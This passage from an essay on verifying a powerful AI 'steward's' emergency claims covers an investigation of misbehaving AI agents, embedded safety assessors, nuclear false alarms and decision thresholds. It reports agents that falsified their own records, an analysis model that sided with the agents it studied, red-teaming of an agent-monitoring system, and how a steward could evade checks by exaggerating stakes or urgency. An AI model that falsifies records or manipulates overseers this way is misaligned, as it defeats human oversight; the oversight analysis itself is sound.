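OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its security, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model too.

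The investigation fell short of what METR thinks a thorough one needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators did interview staff, but their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could say whether a removal mattered to their conclusions. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where they noted it.

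The main weakness was the analysis. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out. They had their own opinions and the right to publish most of them, but they depended on the company they were investigating for data, access and the main tool of analysis.

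A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the forum version of the report, wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that American air accident investigators have, and suggested that the law might have to require it. The steward's rules should include this access from the start, along with inspectors' right of entry.

### Assessors inside AI companies

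In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Later that month, major AI companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

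The agreements that followed differ considerably. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Apollo Research's come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

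| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal staff chat, among other things |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must hear about substantive talks with others |
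| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under a similar rule, a steward could keep an awkward fact out of a report by refusing to confirm it, although readers would learn that it had refused.

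OpenAI also chose three other assessors, including METR, for narrower tasks. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

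Anthropic's terms also vary. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's work on biological risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

Assessors' funding also varies. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts access and computing credits from AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should not have other significant business with the company they assess.

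Outside assessors find problems even with these limits. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, it read the full text and told the public whether it agreed with the reasons for each kind of redaction. An assessor could do the same with the steward's secret evidence, which would narrow the access gap without making the evidence public.

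### When every assessor is weaker than the steward

The only assessor as capable as the steward might be a copy of it. But a copy would probably repeat nearly all the steward's honest mistakes, so its agreement would leave the probability close to 8.7%.

A superintelligent steward might be impossible for anyone to assess, because a weaker assessor could not follow the hardest parts of its argument and the steward could predict what the assessor would check. The Hugging Face investigation gives this view some support. The investigators struggled to understand agents far less capable than a superintelligence, and had to defer to another AI about what much of the records meant.

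The usual reply is that an assessor can check data, predictions and contradictions without following the whole argument. The same investigation supports this. To check whether their records were complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. Without needing to understand the agents' plans, they concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. However, both sets of records came from OpenAI, and some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records.

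A smaller system can also correctly answer questions that a larger one gets wrong. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong even when trained on the correct answers. When the larger model was trained on the smaller one's answers instead, it got 42% of these questions right. But the smaller models had already been trained on the tasks and were slightly more accurate than the larger ones at the start, so this is only modest evidence that a much weaker assessor could correct a superintelligence.

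The reply seems right about refuting claims but much weaker about confirming them. Suppose an assessor never rejects a true claim but catches only one false claim in five. Its approval would raise the probability that the claim is true from 8.7% to just 10.6%. But if the assessor found from the courier's records that the fermentation tank had gone to a brewery, the verifier could reject that part of the claim, however well the steward argued for the rest.

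## Deciding before the checks are finished

Tracing a fermentation tank through a courier's records and testing the flat independently both take time. The steward can say that the group will release the pathogen tomorrow. If that is true, a verifier who insists on finishing his checks will in practice reject a correct warning.

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have far less time than that. A missile from a distant silo arrives in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Declassified records show how these officers handled several false alarms.

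### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a mass missile raid. According to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House note, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that a test scenario had got into the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference of the command centres judged the attack false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to the declassified documents, ten fighters took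 off in response, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him.

Brown assured Carter that new rules about test computers had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data twice entered the system as real, according to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The staff caught the error immediately both times.

The next serious alarm began at about 2.25 in the morning on 3 June 1980. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter, gives the timing. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to go to their planes and start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly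 already landed.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, explains why officers disbelieved the screens within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command centres were seeing different attacks. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message reporting zero missiles to show that the line was working, and a faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen never showed the false figures, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending.

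One false alarm nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but wanted confirmation before waking him. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive's guide dates this to November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, and the hour of that alarm fits Gates's account.

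The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to work with when, on the night of 26 September 1983, satellites reported five missiles launched from the United States. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov checked for visual confirmation and then told the higher command centre that the alarm was false. A press article copied in the AI Incident Database says he had ten minutes to decide, but Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he took less than five and was largely guessing. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch.

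The Soviet procedure that Podvig describes had further steps between Petrov's role and a launch, although people often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

These cases weaken the argument that emergencies leave no time for checking. The officers had only minutes, but the Americans could check because their instruments were already running. However, the cases are evidence only about soundness, because no real attack has tested whether a true warning would get through the same checks in time.

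### Making two kinds of sensor agree

The American system looks for two different physical signs of an attack, a practice called *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars on the ground later track the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can look like an engine to a satellite, but it will not give a radar echo that moves like a missile. In 1960 a radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for an attack, but the moon does not produce the engine heat that satellites detect.

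The system would be unusable without such a cross-check. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms went to the next level, where more senior people joined, and none was an attack.

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite alarm uses up part of the warning time, because the radars detect a missile minutes after the satellites do. The two kinds of sensor can also share a source of error. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a thinly sourced list, attributes two radar alarms in the early 1980s and the 1983 satellite alarm to the sun.

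According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), the most important function of the American satellites so far has been to assure leaders that nobody had launched any missiles. If the satellites detect no launches, that is strong evidence against a mass attack, because they would almost certainly detect one. No comparable system monitors every rented flat for pathogens, so the verifier may learn very little if the city's air samplers detect nothing.

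In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's processed display was wrong even though the sensors were right. Officers discovered the error because some sensor readings reached them by a separate route. The steward's summary of the evidence is like NORAD's display, so a verifier should also receive readings directly from the instruments.

People can still give the display too much weight. The alarm of 3 June lasted more than half an hour even though everyone doubted the data. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), a research website, suggests that this was because the officers were following checklists that had no entry for "I don't trust this thing". It adds that if an AI had produced the display, calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the AI reached its assessment.

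### The cost of waiting two days

Suppose the steward's claim has raised the probability of a real plot to 8.7%, as in the earlier example. An independent test would take two days, never misses a real threat, and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the plot is real, the group has a 5% chance of striking each day. A suspension causes harm C and, if it starts before the attack, prevents the whole loss L.

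If the verifier suspends rights now, the city pays C. If he tests first, there are three ways to lose something:

- The plot is real and the group strikes during the test. The chance of a strike within two days is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the expected loss is 0.087 × 0.0975 × L, or about 0.0085 L.
- The plot is real, the group has not yet struck, and the test detects it. The city then pays C, which adds 0.087 × 0.9025 × C, or about 0.079 C.
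- There is no plot but the test gives a false alarm, which adds 0.913 × 0.01 × C, or about 0.009 C.

Testing first is therefore better when:

0.0085 L + 0.088 C < C

Without rounding along the way, this means that waiting is better unless L is more than about 108 times C.

This number comes from a count over a million months, in which the steward would report 95 real threats and about 1,000 false ones. Testing first would let about nine of the real threats strike but would avoid about 1,000 suspensions, or roughly 108 for each disaster it allowed.

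| Loss if the threat strikes (a suspension costs 1) | Expected loss if he refuses outright | If he tests first | If he suspends now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 108 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 200 | 17 | 1.8 | 1 |

If the true loss is 20, the verifier should wait for the test. But if the steward says it is 200 and the verifier believes the claim, then by the same calculation he should act at once. A steward can therefore escape checking by exaggerating the stakes, and a steward with weak evidence has the most to gain from doing so.

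The steward can also rush the verifier by exaggerating the urgency. If it persuades the verifier that the daily chance of a strike is 20%, waiting stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 30 times the cost of suspension. The verifier should therefore get someone other than the steward to estimate both the loss and the daily risk. A faster test would also help. If the test took one day instead of two, waiting would be better until the loss exceeded about 209 times the cost of suspension. But if the two-day test missed one real threat in ten, that limit would fall to about 56 times.

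The calculation changes if the verifier also counts q, the chance that the suspension leads to a permanent seizure of power. If such a seizure would be about as bad as the disaster, C grows along with L, and testing first is better once q exceeds about 1 in 108, however large a disaster the steward describes. This is a strong reason to wait, though the earlier cautions about q still apply.

### Smaller steps on partial evidence

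The verifier can reduce the risk while the test runs, for example by having police watch the flat. Suppose this costs 5% as much as the suspension and halves the chance of a strike during the two days. Waiting would then be better unless the loss from a strike exceeded about 203 times the cost of suspension.

Strategic Air Command took a small step of this kind when it started its bombers' engines. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because the planes would have had only minutes to escape a real attack, and the crews could not attack without further orders from senior leaders. Even so, the command later began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the crews.

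A steward's rules could match each measure to what other people have confirmed.

| What others have confirmed | What the authorities may do | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the steward has made a specific claim | Watch the flat, sample its drains from outside, warn hospitals | After 2 days |
| An independent test detects the organism | Search the flat and arrest suspects under ordinary warrants | When the warrants expire |
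| The flat contains a living culture, and some of the group are missing | Check vehicles leaving the district, search named buildings | After 3 days |
| The missing people have more of the culture and are still in the city | Close the roads and search more widely | After 7 days, unless a court hears the residents and renews it |

Each measure has its own cost and benefit in the threshold formula, so watching a flat requires much less evidence than closing a city. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack is under way from the job of responding to it. Similarly, the people who decide whether a test has been passed should not carry out the next measure.

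Some steps are less reversible than they look. Reading suspects' private messages, unlike closing a road, can't be undone. Phone companies could instead preserve copies of the messages and release them to police only after the test has detected the organism.

Small steps can also continue, or be repeated, after a warning has been judged false. On 3 June 1980, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had judged the warning false, and stayed in the air for several hours. Three days later, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault when the false missiles reappeared, and Strategic Air Command started its engines again. A measure that lapses automatically ends without anyone having to decide to stop it.

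The main objection to a half measure is that it may warn the attacker. If the group noticed the police outside and became twice as likely to strike on each day of the test, waiting would be better only if an attack would do no more than about 53 times as much harm as suspension. Journalists raised a similar worry in 1980, when they asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might start one of their own, and a defence official could not rule it out.

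A partial measure may also fail. Closing half the roads could do much of the harm of a suspension while the group escapes on the roads left open. So the early steps should be hard for the group to notice, and a measure that works only if it is complete should wait for better evidence. But in some cases only a sudden and complete measure would work, and the verifier must then choose between acting on weak evidence and risking the disaster.

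### Checking afterwards

If the verifier has to act early, people can at least check the claim later. Before any suspension starts, the steward should deposit its evidence, its predictions of what the searches will find, the milder measures it rejected and a list of the other groups it examined. Outsiders would hold cryptographic fingerprints of these records, as in the test of the flat. Assessors would open the records on a fixed date that neither the steward nor the officials who approved its request could postpone.

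Officials do not always keep or release such records voluntarily. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by equipment faults, and could say only that they might occur two or three times a year. Brown promised Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but wanted as little publicity as possible. The public did not learn until 2012 about a third false alarm that spring, which lasted six seconds. In the *Reynolds* case, the widows' families did not read the accident report for about half a century.

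Even good records may not show what went wrong. Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the suspect chip's failure in tests.

With a steward, it may also be unclear afterwards whether the alarm was false. A false missile warning is easy to recognise because no missiles arrive, and starting a bomber's engines could not have stopped them. But if a suspension would have stopped any real plot, a quiet month would follow whether or not there was one, so the probability that there was a plot stays at 8.7%.

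If the verifier refuses the request instead, a real group with a 5% chance of striking each day has about a 79% chance of striking within 30 days. If no attack occurs in that time, the probability that the group is real falls to about 2%.

Overseers should not refuse a credible request just to learn from the result, but they can record what happened after requests they refused for other reasons, remembering that these were probably the weaker ones. For the requests they granted, they can compare the steward's sealed predictions, such as three flasks of culture behind a particular wall, with what the police found.

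### No verification, no suspension

Some people might prefer a rule that never lets the steward suspend rights before someone independent has confirmed the threat. It would block false claims that fail the checks, and the steward could not get around it by describing a larger or nearer disaster. Officials could apply it under pressure without having to win an argument with a superintelligence. An honest steward would also have good reason to help people build sensors and prepare laboratories years before it needed them.

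The objection to this rule is that it would also block true warnings that nobody can confirm in time. In the earlier count, waiting for the two-day test let about nine of 95 real threats strike. If no usable test existed for a fifth of the 95, the rule would block another 19 warnings. An informant's phrase might be the only sign of an attack, and people would then die because the steward could not prove that its warning was true.

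Supporters of the rule could reply that an exception for untestable threats would attract false claims. Untestable claims would then probably be false more often than testable ones, and the verifier would have the least protection against them.

American practice after June 1980 offers a compromise. According to a Defense Department fact sheet, NORAD's commander had to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. A steward's rules could likewise require independent confirmation for any broad suspension but allow brief, narrow measures without it. The rules would have to limit how often the steward could take such measures, because fifteen two-day measures in a row would amount to a 30-day suspension.

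This seems better than either extreme, but it would still fail in some real emergencies. People can reduce the harm by making it safer to wait. Podvig explains that Soviet planners put missiles in hardened silos so that enough would survive an attack for the country to retaliate, which meant they did not need to launch on an unconfirmed warning for fear of losing them all. A city with spare hospital beds, stocks of protective masks and laboratories ready to develop a vaccine could also wait longer for a test. But these preparations would help much less against a pathogen that spread too fast for hospitals to contain.
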